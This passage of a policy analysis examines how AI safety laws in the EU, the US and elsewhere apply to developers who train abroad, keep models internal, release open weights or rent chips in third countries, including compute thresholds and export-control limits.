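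The company might still gain something on copyright by moving. If it used books that Singapore lets it copy, and the finished model contained none of them, it would have a good defence in many of the countries where it sold the model, because copyright depends on where the copying happened. The same move can fail to avoid these safety duties, which depend on who the developer is and where it sells.

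Congress would have to say expressly that any federal safety law covered training runs abroad. American inspectors could not enter the data centre without Singapore's consent, but they could demand documents from the headquarters and question the engineers there.

#### A company uses its model only internally

Ordinary market access rules don't work for models that a company uses only internally, because there is no product to keep out. The EU could instead let a company sell its other models in Europe only if it handled its internal ones safely. This would give European regulators some power over American developers, but it would be harder to defend in a trade dispute, since the product on sale might be safe.

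The company's home government can enforce safety requirements much more easily, because it can require reports, protect whistleblowers and punish managers without waiting for a release. But it should choose carefully what triggers these duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if the rules apply only once a company finds a dangerous ability in its model, the company has a reason not to look. This is a bigger problem for internal models, because nobody outside the company can test them.

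Rules on use may address part of the problem. If the company uses its model to trade shares, for example, financial regulators can act on the trading, but they would have no reason to examine how well the company guarded the weights.

If the home government does not want to regulate, other countries have few options. The United States could withhold chips from a foreign company, but no foreign government has similar power over an American company.

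#### A foreign developer gives its weights away

The EU's AI Act can apply to a Chinese company even if it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download for free, as long as it does so in the course of business and makes the model available in the EU. But a fine would be harder to collect if the company has no European assets.

European regulators could act against local businesses that build products on the model. They might tell a hospital or a bank not to use a model whose developer had no safety documentation. That would protect patients and customers from a badly made product, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model from using it.

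A training run can also be too small to trigger safety requirements. The run for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, falls below the general thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea. Even perfect enforcement of the safety duties tied to those thresholds would not have affected it unless the European Commission had specifically added it to the EU's list.

The developer's own government could act before publication, and chip controls could make the run slower or smaller. The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights, but the November rule formally removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for them, according to Morrison Foerster. Even that classification would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model it had trained in China.

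#### A company rents chips in a third country

The November rule now makes it hard for Chinese companies to carry out the largest training runs on American chips rented in Malaysia, although its purpose is unrelated to training safety. A data centre can offer roughly 760 H100s without a licence. A single customer using all of them would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A company could rent from several unconnected data centres, but it would then have to divide the run between them.

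The rule would not stop a British company that rented 10,000 H100s in the same building and reached 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The UK has no safety rule that applies to training. If the company sold the finished model in France, it would have to comply with the EU's duties. If it kept the model in London for its own use, it would probably have no duties under any of the safety laws discussed here.

Britain could change that by regulating its own companies, and the United States could do so by attaching conditions to the data centre's next chip licence. Malaysia could act more directly than either, because the building, the operator and the power supply are all on its territory. It would risk losing business to a neighbour with looser rules, but customers who needed tens of thousands of chips might have to wait for the neighbour to build a data centre.
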